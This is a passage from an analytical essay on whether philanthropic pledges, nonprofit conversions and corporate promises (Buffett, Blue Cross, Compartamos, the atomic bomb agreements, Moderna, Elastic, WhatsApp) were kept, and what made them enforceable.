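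Buffett did not keep the money, and many people would accept his reason for changing his plan. But his children gained control of it, and the Gates Foundation lost gifts it had good reason to expect. A promise to give to charity in general is easier to keep than a promise to a particular charity, because the donor can change almost everything else about the plan without breaking the promise.

That July Buffett also set a deadline for giving away his remaining shares, which would go to the four foundations "one way or the other by December 31, 2034", according to the Berkshire Hathaway announcement. Hanson notes that the deadline applies to handing over the shares, not to spending the money. In 2010 Buffett had wanted the proceeds spent within ten years of his estate being settled.

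Hanson concludes that the promise held, but he wrote the day after Buffett's death, when most of the fortune had yet to change hands. There are good reasons to expect that the rest will be given away. Buffett could have rewritten his will while he lived, but now nobody can, and courts can enforce it. He also said the will would be open to the public at the county courthouse, so outsiders should be able to check it.

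### Who controls the money afterwards

About 80% of what the original signers gave went to private foundations, mostly their own. Donors can't simply take this money back, but they and their families can decide who receives it and how fast. American law requires foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and some running costs count toward that. Over five years, the foundation of the AOL founder Steve Case and his wife Jean paid about $1.6 million to its trustees and best-paid staff, and less than $1 million in grants. That is an extreme case, and the foundations set up by living original signers paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, well above the minimum.

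Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, have kept more control than a foundation would allow. In 2015 they promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, and they set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company, to manage the money. Collins and colleagues explain that the couple keep control of any shares they move into the company. They can spend the proceeds on grants, lobbying, political donations or for-profit investments. They would get a tax deduction for giving shares to a foundation but get none for moving them into the company, so they evidently value the flexibility. That flexibility could be useful if, say, a promising treatment needs investors more than grants.

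But moving shares into a company they control does not commit the couple to giving those shares away. Only money that leaves the company for charity has been given away, and the company reports $7.22 billion in grants. It does not have to disclose its assets, and outsiders clearly know very little about them. Collins and colleagues guess that it may hold over $300 billion, which is more than their own estimate of the couple's whole fortune. The company has also shifted its grants away from racial justice and similar causes, and some groups that had relied on it lost their funding.

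Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge, a charity based in London, sign a legally binding contract to donate a chosen percentage of what they personally receive when they sell their shares. Under the Giving Pledge, by contrast, no event makes the gift due and the donor owes it to nobody. Founders Pledge members sign before they know what their shares will be worth, when promising requires little sacrifice and they may still feel generous.

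Members have pledged billions of dollars and have so far paid much less. Many have not sold their companies, and a member whose company fails owes nothing, so the gap is not a default rate. A better measure would be the share of members who paid what they owed on time, counting only those who sold their companies. The contract may never require a founder who becomes very rich but never sells to pay. That founder can borrow against the shares to live well in the meantime. A charity that relies on entrepreneurs' goodwill might also hesitate to sue one.

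Feeney left himself no such choice. In 1984, aged 53, he secretly and irrevocably transferred his 38.75% stake in Duty Free Shoppers to a charitable foundation. When the stake was sold in 1997 for about $1.6 billion, the money already belonged to his charities, so they had also received the kind of growth that outpaces other donors' giving. His foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. He died in 2023, having lived in a modest apartment in San Francisco. He signed the Giving Pledge in 2011, 27 years after the transfer, so the pledge could add almost nothing to the evidence his conduct had already provided.

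The transfer was a good signal in Spence's sense, because it would have cost a man who later changed his mind far more. But Feeney still influenced how the foundation spent the money, and the foundation could have kept it for generations if it had not decided to close. He could also give away only his own stake. His partners kept theirs, as outside investors in a technology company would if its founder gave his stake away.

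## Nonprofits that became for-profit companies

Feeney could give away only his own stake, but a founder who sets up a nonprofit can commit a whole enterprise, because a nonprofit has no owners. It may make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it, beyond paying them reasonable salaries. It must also use its assets for the purpose in its charter. In the United States, a state's attorney general can sue to enforce these rules, which makes them much stronger than a pledge. The people a charity is supposed to help usually can't sue, so enforcement depends largely on whether officials are watching.

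A nonprofit can become a for-profit company or sell its business to one. Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101* explains that federal law and almost all state laws permanently dedicate a nonprofit's assets to charity. A nonprofit that converts must therefore give the full value of its assets to another nonprofit with a similar purpose. For example, if a charitable hospital worth $100 million becomes a for-profit company, $100 million should go to a nonprofit such as a foundation that pays for clinics.

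That rule protects the money but doesn't govern how the new owners run the hospital. They could close the emergency room while the foundation does excellent work elsewhere. Judging any conversion therefore requires finding out both whether the business kept serving its old mission and whether the money stayed charitable.

### Cheap sales of health plans

Many American conversions in the 1980s and 1990s involved health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that provide or arrange members' care for a fixed fee. Most HMOs began as nonprofits, but this was weak evidence of their founders' motives. State laws at first banned for-profit HMOs, and a 1973 federal law gave grants only to nonprofit ones, according to an article from about 1996 in The American Prospect by a co-director of the West Coast office of Consumers Union, a campaign group. A founder who cared only about money would therefore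 have chosen the same form as an idealist. By the mid-1980s nearly every state had lifted its ban, and for-profit companies' share of California's HMO market rose from 16% in 1980 to 65% in 1994.

Managers generally said they needed capital to expand. They could also gain personally by buying shares in the new company at a low price and waiting for the stock market to value them properly. The article gives four examples of how low the official valuations were.

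| Health plan | Value at conversion | Later market value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare (California) | $360,000 | $45 million, within a year | 125 |
| Family Health Plan (California) | $38 million | $135 million, two years after approval | 3.6 |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 | $20 million, about two years later | 200 |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million | $40 million, about a year later | 10 |

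Some of the increase may have come from new investment or a rising market, especially at Family Health Plan. But PacifiCare can hardly have become 125 times more valuable in under a year. Some regulators had counted only tangible property, although an HMO's most valuable assets may be its name, contracts with doctors and subscriber list.

California's regulators did better with HealthNet, which announced in 1991 that it wanted to convert and valued itself at $104 million. After they rejected that figure, competitors began bidding for the company. HealthNet turned them all down but had to give a new foundation $300 million in cash and 80% of its shares, together worth $800–900 million by 1996. Even then, 33 executives paid just $1.5 million for the other 20%, which was worth about $315 million by April 1996. (At that price the foundation's 80% would have been worth about $1.26 billion, so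 it had presumably sold some shares earlier.)

### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California, a much larger nonprofit insurer, tried to avoid the rule by not formally converting. It moved about 90% of its assets into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, and kept 80% of the shares. The rest sold to the public for $517 million, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. Blue Cross argued that it owed the public nothing because the nonprofit still existed, and regulators approved the plan in December 1992.

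A state legislator then persuaded Blue Cross to promise charitable donations of at least $5 million a year for 20 years. That adds up to $100 million, but at 7% interest it was worth only about $53 million at the start. Gary Mendoza, who had become the state's corporations commissioner, wanted far more. In September 1994 Blue Cross offered to put all of its assets into a foundation. But Blue Cross's own directors would have run the foundation, which could have contributed to election campaigns and paid for research useful to WellPoint.

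Consumer groups, doctors and unions objected, and Mendoza kept negotiating. According to Consumer Reports (2013), Blue Cross gave up more than $3.2 billion in the final deal, approved in 1996, or 32 times the $100 million. The money went to two new foundations. Most board members of the larger one, the California Endowment, were new and independent. Most board members of the other, the California HealthCare Foundation, were former Blue Cross directors, but that foundation could not take part in politics. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) reports that the regulator hired independent consultants to value the company, and that the foundations received both cash and shares. The shares would gain value if the consultants had set the price too low.

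The same law produced very different results elsewhere. In 1995, Georgia's legislature let the state's Blue Cross plan convert without leaving anything to charity, and it took three years and a lawsuit to get an $80 million charitable foundation. When Empire Blue Cross converted in New York, the state government took the proceeds instead of letting them go to an independent charity. *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* describes how the state used the money to subsidise health care institutions and repay political obligations.

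Still, a great deal of money stayed charitable. Grantmakers In Health counted more than 134 foundations created by health conversions over fifteen years, which together held over $15 billion. In California, a regulator with the power to refuse the conversion secured the $3.2 billion. It did not come from managers' good intentions, since Blue Cross's management had resisted paying it.

### What happened to the insurers' customers

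The California Endowment's billions don't show how WellPoint treated its customers. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied Blue Cross conversions in 11 states. Where the converting insurer had a large market share, it and its rivals raised premiums afterwards. More people also enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, perhaps because some families could no longer afford private cover.

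An earlier study by Hall and Conover, summarised in *In This Issue*, found little sign that conversions had made insurance less affordable or accessible at the state level. Doctors and hospitals lost the most, because the converted plans demanded deep discounts from them. This study and Dafny's can both be right, because an increase limited to markets with a dominant insurer may not show up in a state's average. Dafny's result is more relevant to a decisive technology, since its winner would probably have few serious competitors.

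### What happened to the hospitals' patients

Comparing a hospital before and after conversion can be misleading, because nonprofit hospitals often convert when they are running out of money. If services get worse, they might have got worse without the conversion too, or the hospital might have closed without it.

Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar hospitals that did not (Healio, *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes*, 2014). The typical converting hospital had been running a loss equal to 1.2% of its total revenue, according to Cutler's commentary on the study, *Who Benefits From Health System Change?* (2014). From two years before conversion to two years after, its margin improved by 2.2 percentage points, significantly more than at the matched hospitals. Joynt and colleagues detected no difference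 in death rates, quality of care or the proportion of poor patients. But Cutler points out that they did not measure free care or check whether hospitals had dropped unprofitable services.

*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared 258 public hospitals that moved to private control between 2000 and 2018 with 802 that stayed public. Revenue per patient rose by about 6%, enough to turn a loss into a modest surplus. Admissions fell by 8%, and admissions of Medicaid patients, who usually bring in less money, fell by 15%. In areas where a few hospitals dominated, Medicaid admissions fell by 12% across the whole area, so other hospitals were not taking in the patients who had been turned away. A revised version of the paper estimates that the privatisations caused about 920 extra deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year. The savings come to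 roughly $750,000 per additional death, far below the values that American agencies normally place on preventing a death.

The two studies examined different changes, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Joynt and colleagues studied hospitals that became for-profit. Duggan and colleagues studied hospitals that left government control, and only 28% of those deals involved a for-profit operator. Medicaid admissions appear to have fallen under nonprofit operators too, and the estimates are too imprecise to show which kind of operator cut them more. The fall therefore can't be attributed to the profit motive alone. Public hospitals had also treated more poor patients than private ones, so a new operator had more of them to turn away. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that a review of 13 studies from high-income countries also found that care typically got worse after public hospitals were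 privatised.

Other research does find harm when hospitals become for-profit. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) studied conversions between 1984 and 1995 in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* More elderly patients died after treatment in the first two years following a conversion, while staffing fell and profits rose. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. They found no similar decline when for-profit hospitals converted in the other direction, which suggests that the disruption of changing owners was not the only cause.

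Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, took a different approach to the problem of failing hospitals. About half of American states have passed laws regulating conversions, and some let the attorney general or another agency veto them. Hospitals in states with more such hurdles convert less often, for reasons that may be unrelated to their finances. Herpfer and colleagues used these differences to estimate that conversion causes hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer Medicaid patients and perform more profitable surgery. Patients also become less satisfied. The method assumes that the laws affect hospitals only by preventing conversions. Herpfer and colleagues ran many checks on this assumption, but a state that tightens its conversion law might also start watching its nonprofit hospitals more closely.

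They also found that converted hospitals did not become more profitable overall, because the hospitals paid more tax and received less public support. The services the hospitals cut were ones that nonprofit hospitals must provide to keep their federal tax exemption. So before converting, the hospitals may have provided those services less out of devotion to their charters than because stopping would have lost them money.

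Cutler and Jill Horwitz counted about 330 conversions among some 5,000 nonprofit hospitals between 1970 and 1995, or 7%. Nonprofit status is therefore fairly durable in ordinary conditions, but few hospital managers had the chance to become as rich as HealthNet's managers did.

### Compartamos

Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a nonprofit, funded by grants from donors, that made small loans, mostly to poor women. In 2000 it moved its lending into a for-profit company, which became a bank in 2006. By then it was charging borrowers about 86% interest a year, or nearly 100% with tax, and earning more than 50% a year on its shareholders' capital. In April 2007 its shareholders, who had originally invested about $6 million, sold 30% of the company for about $450 million, which valued the company at around $1.5 billion.

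Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and won a Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit, compared Compartamos to the moneylenders that microcredit was meant to replace. Compartamos's founders, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, answered that profits would attract the investment needed to reach millions of people whom donors could never afford to serve. The company grew from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006, and passed two million within a few years of the share sale.

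The growth was real, but the share sale raised no money for lending because existing shareholders sold all of the shares and kept the proceeds. Profits from borrowers paid for much of the earlier growth. The nonprofit was already using the high interest rates to finance its expansion before it became a company.

The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman later tested whether Compartamos's rates had to be so high. They worked with the company to vary its interest rates at random across 80 regions of Mexico for 29 months. Where rates were lower, people borrowed so much more that the company's profits were unchanged. At least for cuts of the size tested, Compartamos could have served more people at lower rates without earning less. This weakens the claim that wide access required high rates, although the managers could not have known the result in 2007.

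Karlan, Zinman and Manuela Angelucci also studied whether the loans helped borrowers, using a randomised expansion of Compartamos in northern Mexico. They found modest benefits and little sign of harm, but no clear rise in household income. This suggests that the company was neither ruining its customers nor lifting them out of poverty.

Most of the money stayed with organisations that had a public purpose. The original nonprofit, the World Bank's investment arm and the American charity Accion together owned about two-thirds of the company before the sale. Private investors, including Compartamos's directors and managers, owned the other third. The public-purpose shareholders did far better than the charities behind PacifiCare because they had kept shares instead of accepting a low cash price. But the private investors still made a large gain, holding a third of a $1.5 billion company that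 donors had helped to start.

### Whether converted lenders leave the poor behind

Researchers use the term *mission drift* for a lender's gradual move away from poor clients. They usually measure it by average loan size, because poorer people tend to borrow less. In 2009 the economists Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared different types of microfinance lender around the world. At the typical nonprofit, 85% of borrowers were women, compared with 52% at the typical microfinance bank, and the loans were much smaller. But nonprofits charged a median interest rate of 25% after inflation, compared with 13% at the banks. A $100 loan takes almost as much staff time as a $1,000 loan, so lenders have to charge a higher rate on small loans to cover their costs.

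The comparison doesn't show that conversion causes drift, since banks may have served better-off people from the start. In 2010, Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked at changes over time and found that average loans had not grown in the industry as a whole. Bert D'Espallier and colleagues later followed lenders through conversion and found that loans got larger while interest rates fell. The average loan size alone doesn't show whether a lender has abandoned poor people, added richer clients without dropping any poor ones, or kept old clients who have prospered and want to borrow more.

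### The sale of .org

The proposed sale of the .org registry would have kept the proceeds in charitable use but transferred the business to private investors. The registry maintains the list of internet addresses ending in .org, which many charities use, and collects an annual fee for each. The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit, has run it since 2003 for its parent, the Internet Society, which is also a nonprofit. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the business for $1.135 billion to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm that planned to turn the registry into a for-profit company.

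The Internet Society would have kept the full price from selling the .org registry as an endowment for its work on internet access and standards, replacing an uncertain yearly income. The deal was respectable under the rule that kept Blue Cross's billions in charitable use. The objections were about how the registry would behave after the sale. It would have taken on $360 million of debt, and its users feared higher fees and less protection from censorship. Few would have left, because moving a well-known charity to a new web address is difficult.

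Ethos offered to limit fee increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let fees more than double. It also proposed a council to protect free expression and offered to write these promises into the registry's contract. Critics doubted that the council would be independent.

The Internet Society's sale of the registry needed the consent of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. ICANN is based in California, so the state's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised it as a charity. In April 2020 he urged it to refuse, citing the buyer's secrecy and the risk that debt would weaken the registry. Two weeks later ICANN's board withheld its consent. The Internet Society's board had approved the deal, so the registry is still a nonprofit only because an outside body could block the sale.

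### Capital as a reason to convert

A nonprofit can't sell shares in itself, so it must fund its growth with gifts, loans and surpluses. If its mission needs far more money than that, it could fail at the mission by refusing to convert. Suppose a nonprofit's business is worth $100 million and investors put in another $300 million at a fair price. The nonprofit then owns a quarter of a $400 million company. If the new money helps the company grow to $2 billion, the nonprofit's quarter is worth $500 million, five times what it had before.

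How much the nonprofit keeps depends heavily on the starting price. If insiders persuade a regulator that the business is worth only $20 million, the nonprofit gets 20/320 of the company, or about 6%, and ends up with $125 million. It would seem to have profited from the conversion, although $375 million that should have belonged to the nonprofit would belong to others. Even at a fair price, the nonprofit would lose control to investors who own three-quarters of the shares and may not care about its mission.

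The argument for conversion is most convincing for a failing hospital, which may have to choose between converting and closing. A for-profit hospital that still has an emergency room, even a smaller one, is better for its neighbours than an empty building. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) finds that nonprofit hospitals with poor finances are only half as likely to be taken over as similar for-profit ones, so bad managers may stay in charge for longer. It also finds that a nonprofit hospital's nonfinancial performance has no bearing on its chance of being taken over, so takeovers don't discipline managers who neglect the mission.

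The argument was weaker for the health plans. The American Prospect article, written by a campaigner against such deals, says that nonprofit insurers and hospitals had shown no sign of a capital shortage, and that most analysts thought the hospitals had expanded too much. When managers say they need capital, an observer can check whether the new money goes into the business or to people selling their shares, and whether the nonprofit could have raised it without giving up control. Some foundations control large companies that also have outside shareholders, so a nonprofit doesn't always have to choose between control and growth. The same questions apply to OpenAI, whose 2025 restructuring left its nonprofit with a minority of the company's shares.

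## Promises to share a technology with others

Ethos Capital promised to limit the fees for .org addresses if ICANN let it buy the registry. Companies and governments that are still developing a technology often make similar promises to give others access to it or limit what they will charge. They tend to do so while they need something from the people they are addressing, such as expertise, a licence or approval for a merger, and the promises are harder to keep once they have what they need.

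### The atomic bomb

In 1941 Britain's research on an atomic bomb was ahead of America's, and British leaders responded coolly when President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, had warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset". The Americans were soon spending far more than Britain could, and in January 1943 they sharply cut the information they shared with Britain.

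British scientists could still help the Americans finish sooner, and in August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred each country from using the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same research would exchange information fully, but exchanges about large plants would depend on ad hoc arrangements. The President would decide what share Britain got of any industrial benefits after the war. The two men went further in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, agreeing in an aide-mémoire (a short written record of their talks) that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

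Roosevelt died the following April. When British officials cited the Hyde Park paper that summer, the Americans couldn't find their copy. Someone had filed it with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently thinking that "Tube Alloys", the project's code name, had something to do with ships.

According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, President Truman signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with its own plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it was meant to include designs for plants. His position has some support in the Quebec Agreement, which treated plants separately and aimed to finish the bomb during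 the war, but none in the Hyde Park paper, though that promise was Roosevelt's.

Congress had not promised anything. Roosevelt had never submitted either agreement to the Senate, and hardly anyone in Congress knew about them. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to share most atomic information, with no exception for Britain. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) lists the Quebec Agreement as a treaty in force from the day of signature, although Britain did not publish it until 1954. Under American law, however, a later Act of Congress overrides an agreement made by a president alone, and Britain had no court in which to complain.

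It is hard to say how much difference the secrecy made. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. But leading senators were furious when they learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and they wanted the veto removed, so earlier disclosure might only have ended the agreement sooner. Secrecy also obstructed a replacement, because the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, and American negotiators argued that publishing a new agreement would upset the talks on international control of atomic energy.

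The Americans had other reasons for caution. Police had arrested a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and atomic plants in Britain would be vulnerable in another war. Still, Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that the Americans cooperated much more readily on uranium, which benefited them, than on sharing information, which benefited Britain.

Uranium was Britain's best remaining bargaining chip. In July 1946 the two countries agreed to split new ore equally. Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short, and the United States reopened negotiations in late 1947 partly to get at this stockpile. The resulting deal of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement. The United States consistently got most of the available ore, while Britain got information exchanges in nine areas, as far as each country's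 laws allowed. Arneson reports that the Americans shared less in practice than Britain wanted, and that the 1946 Act was the limiting factor.

Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own bomb, which it first tested in 1952. It tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In July 1958 Congress amended the Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a new agreement within days. By then Britain needed the help less than it had in 1946 and had more to offer in return.

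### AstraZeneca's vaccine at cost

By the spring of 2020, the University of Oxford had designed a promising Covid vaccine but couldn't manufacture it on a large scale. According to an LSE blog post, its default policy was to offer royalty-free licences to any suitable maker for the duration of the pandemic, as defined by the World Health Organization. Hancock (2020) reports in *Oxford’s COVID vaccine deal with AstraZeneca raises concerns about access and pricing* that Oxford reversed this policy and gave the drug company AstraZeneca an exclusive licence.

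In return, AstraZeneca accepted a limit on its prices. Quartz's *AstraZeneca has decided to make money from the pandemic after all* reports that Sarah Gilbert, one of the vaccine's chief scientists, had pressed for this limit. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University announces landmark partnership with AstraZeneca* (2020) publicly stated that both partners would operate "on a not-for-profit basis for the duration of the coronavirus pandemic".

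AstraZeneca's promise to sell the Oxford vaccine at cost during the pandemic was stronger than an ordinary corporate promise, because Oxford had a contract and AstraZeneca had needed Oxford's licence. But outsiders could not check the terms. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF 2022) found no readable definition of cost or of the "pandemic period" in the redacted copy of the licence. It also objected that AstraZeneca could charge 20% above cost and could itself declare the pandemic over from July 2021.

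In November 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would start making a modest profit on new orders, while low-income countries would still pay cost. The WHO's declaration of a global emergency remained in effect until May 2023. Oxfam (2021) accused the company of breaking repeated promises, including one never to profit in any low- or middle-income country. AstraZeneca probably broke its promise as most people had understood it, even though it kept to its contract.

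Yet the promise affected what people paid. Meyer (2021) reports in *AstraZeneca shifts away from nonprofit model for its COVID-19 vaccine* that the vaccine had slightly reduced AstraZeneca's earnings so far that year, and that it still had hundreds of millions of doses to deliver at no profit. AstraZeneca had taken in $2.2 billion from the vaccine in nine months. Pfizer, which had made no such promise, expected $36 billion for the year. Pfizer sold more doses in rich countries, but it also charged several times as much.

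### Moderna's patent pledge

Moderna had never sold a product when it pledged on 8 October 2020 that, "while the pandemic continues", it would not enforce its Covid-related patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. In March 2022, when it was earning billions from its own vaccine, it announced that it would never enforce the patents over vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries, but that it expected companies elsewhere to respect its intellectual property. That August it sued Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, whose vaccine also used messenger RNA.

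Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna's pledge had given them permission to use its patents until the WHO ended the emergency. In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court of Justice accepted much of this. He rejected Moderna's arguments that the pledge did not cover companies already developing vaccines, and that the pandemic ended country by country once doses were plentiful, which in Britain meant July 2021. He held that the pledge amounted to consent, so Pfizer and BioNTech had not infringed Moderna's patents while the consent lasted.

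But he also held that Moderna could withdraw its consent, and had done so on 7 March 2022. The pledge ended with a standard paragraph of the kind American companies use to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. It described the pledge's forward-looking statements as "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge thought a reasonable reader would conclude that Moderna had kept the right to change its mind. He found no contract, because Moderna had made no offer to Pfizer and BioNTech, and they had neither accepted one nor given anything in return. Since the two companies had been developing their vaccine before the pledge, they conceded that they had not relied on it.

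Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, objects that the standard paragraph almost certainly played no part in Moderna's intentions. In his view, the ruling let Moderna go back on its pledge 14 months early. He also thinks Pfizer could have proved reliance, because it would have charged a different price if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. That seems plausible, but Pfizer did not make the argument. A German court reached a similar result in March 2025, accepting that Moderna had withdrawn its permission in March 2022 (Global Legal Post, *Covid-19 vaccine battle between Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech heats up*).

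The ruling could also weaken the promise to the 92 poorer countries, even though Moderna used the word "never" and the text reproduced in the judgment has no paragraph of disclaimers. The judge held that consent without a contract can be withdrawn, so a manufacturer that hasn't relied on the new promise might have no better protection than Pfizer had. He suggested that a manufacturer wanting certainty in 2020 should have asked Moderna for a contract, which it would probably have got on good terms.

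Moderna did not try to take its rivals' vaccine off the market. According to *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* (Klos, 2025), it sought money only for sales after 8 March 2022. It therefore sought no payment for sales in at least the first 17 of the 31 months between its pledge and the end of the WHO's emergency, including the months when vaccines were scarcest. Its right to payment still depended on whether its patents were valid. In December 2025 the UK Supreme Court's *Pfizer Limited and others (Appellants) v ModernaTX, Inc* (2025) left one of them valid, but an American patent board had ruled two others invalid.

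Companies that had promised nothing behaved in much the same way. Noonan (2026) observes in *A return to normalcy* that almost all owners of relevant patents held back at first and later began to enforce them, and that none has asked a court to stop a rival's sales. Arbutus and Genevant, which had made no comparable pledge, sued Moderna in February 2022, a week before Moderna revised its own pledge. In 2020, a forecaster could have predicted when Moderna would sue about as well by ignoring its pledge and estimating when suing would no longer seem disgraceful.

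### Software that stayed free

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each built a business around software that anyone could use, change and redistribute under an open-source licence. Such a licence attracts users and volunteers to a young company. Once the software is popular, the licence also lets much larger companies, such as Amazon, sell it as a service without paying the developer.

In 2018, when Elastic published the code for some of its paid features, it told users that it had not changed the licence on its existing open-source code, "and we never will". In January 2021 it announced that new versions of its search engine, Elasticsearch, would carry licences restricting companies from offering it as a service. HashiCorp made a similar change to Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computers, in August 2023. The company behind Redis, a widely used database, said in 2018 that the core program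 would keep its permissive licence, but dropped that licence in March 2024. The programmer who created Redis had stepped down as its maintainer four years earlier.

Each company could do this because it controlled enough of the rights to set new terms for its next version, though not for versions it had already released. Elastic's old licence, for example, granted every user a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy and modify the code. If Elastic had sued someone for using an old version, the user could have relied on the licence as a complete defence. The other two licences do not use the word "irrevocable", but neither lets the owner cancel it just because the owner has changed its mind.

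When a company drops its open-source licence, others can still develop the last open version separately, which programmers call forking. Amazon forked Elasticsearch to create OpenSearch, and groups of companies forked Terraform to create OpenTofu and Redis to create Valkey. Valkey started about a week after Redis changed its licence. Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024 and Redis did so in 2025, perhaps partly because users could switch to the forks.

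The companies had a reasonable case for changing course. If a cloud provider takes most of the income from a program, its developer may not be able to afford to improve it. But Elastic already knew about this problem when it said "never" in 2018.

Forks succeed only when someone can afford to maintain them. The licence gives people the code as released, without later improvements or the developer's staff. Old software can remain useful for years with modest work, but an old AI model may fall behind quickly and be very expensive to replace. Meta's past releases of open models therefore offer only limited reassurance.

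### Patents in technical standards

A phone can connect to any Wi-Fi network because manufacturers follow the same technical standard. Engineers from many companies meet to write these standards, and they often choose methods that one of the companies has patented. The patent owner faces competition from other methods until the engineers choose, but afterwards every manufacturer needs the patented method.

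Suppose a patented method would save 5 cents per device compared with the best alternative. Before the standard exists, no manufacturer would pay more than 5 cents for the method. Once the standard requires it, a device without it won't connect to anything, and the patent owner could perhaps demand several dollars. Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise, before the standard is set, that they will license their patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an owner refuses, they can choose another method.

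Motorola made such promises to the bodies responsible for Wi-Fi and the H.264 video compression standard. In October 2010 it offered Microsoft licences for each standard at 2.25% of the price of products that used it, such as the Xbox game console, or $4.50 per standard on a $200 console. Microsoft sued, arguing that these demands broke Motorola's promises.

Judge James Robart, in Seattle, held that the promises were contracts between Motorola and the standards bodies, and that Microsoft could enforce them because they were meant to benefit companies like it. In April 2013 he set the reasonable royalty at about 3.5 cents per Xbox for Wi-Fi and just over half a cent for H.264. Motorola had asked for roughly 130 times the Wi-Fi rate and 800 times the H.264 rate. It said its letters were only opening offers, but a jury found that it had not acted in good faith and awarded Microsoft about $14.5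 million. Most of that covered the cost of moving a warehouse out of Germany, where Motorola was trying to block Microsoft's sales. An appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2015.

Google bought Motorola's phone business during this dispute, and the promises continued to apply whether or not Google's managers felt bound by what Motorola had written years earlier.

Like Moderna, Motorola had made a general statement that any company in the industry could read. But Motorola made its promises to particular organisations, which gave it something valuable in return by building its patents into their standards, and it didn't reserve a right to change its mind. Its promise was much vaguer than Moderna's, since "reasonable" could mean almost any price. The judge had to work out a figure, which took a long trial and dozens of pages of analysis. Microsoft was able to wait for that, but a small manufacturer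 might have paid what Motorola asked.

### WhatsApp's privacy assurances

The founders of the messaging service WhatsApp, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and collected little information about their users. When Facebook agreed in February 2014 to buy the company for $19 billion, Koum wrote, "Here's what will change for you, our users: nothing." A month later he said that he would not have made the deal if it had meant changing WhatsApp's values.

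Facebook also needed the European Commission to approve the purchase, and told it that it could not reliably match people's WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal that October. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for adverts and friend suggestions.

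In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information. It found that matching the accounts had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. The fine was not for breaking Koum's promise to users, and it did not undo the purchase or stop the data sharing. It came to less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp.

WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton left Facebook in 2017, giving up shares worth about $850 million, and his co-founder Jan Koum left the next year. Acton later told Forbes that Facebook had coached him to tell regulators that merging the two companies' data would be difficult. His willingness to give up so much money over a principle suggests that the founders' assurances may well have been sincere, but those assurances stopped mattering once Facebook owned the company.

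Facebook did keep some of Koum's promises. WhatsApp finished encrypting its messages in 2016 so that the company itself could not read them. Koum had also told users to expect no adverts "interrupting your communication", and when WhatsApp introduced adverts in 2025, it put them in a separate tab from people's chats.

### Which promises held

The table treats Elastic's assurance about future versions separately from its licence for old ones, because only the licence held.

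| Promise | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, 1944: full atomic collaboration after the war | Nobody | Congress ended most of it within two years |
| AstraZeneca, 2020: no profit during the pandemic | Oxford, under a partly secret contract | Sales at cost for most of a year, then profits on new orders in richer countries |
| Moderna, 2020: no patent enforcement during the pandemic | Rivals, until Moderna withdrew it | Withdrawn after 17 months |
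| Elastic, 2018: no change of licence, ever | Nobody | Broken in under three years |
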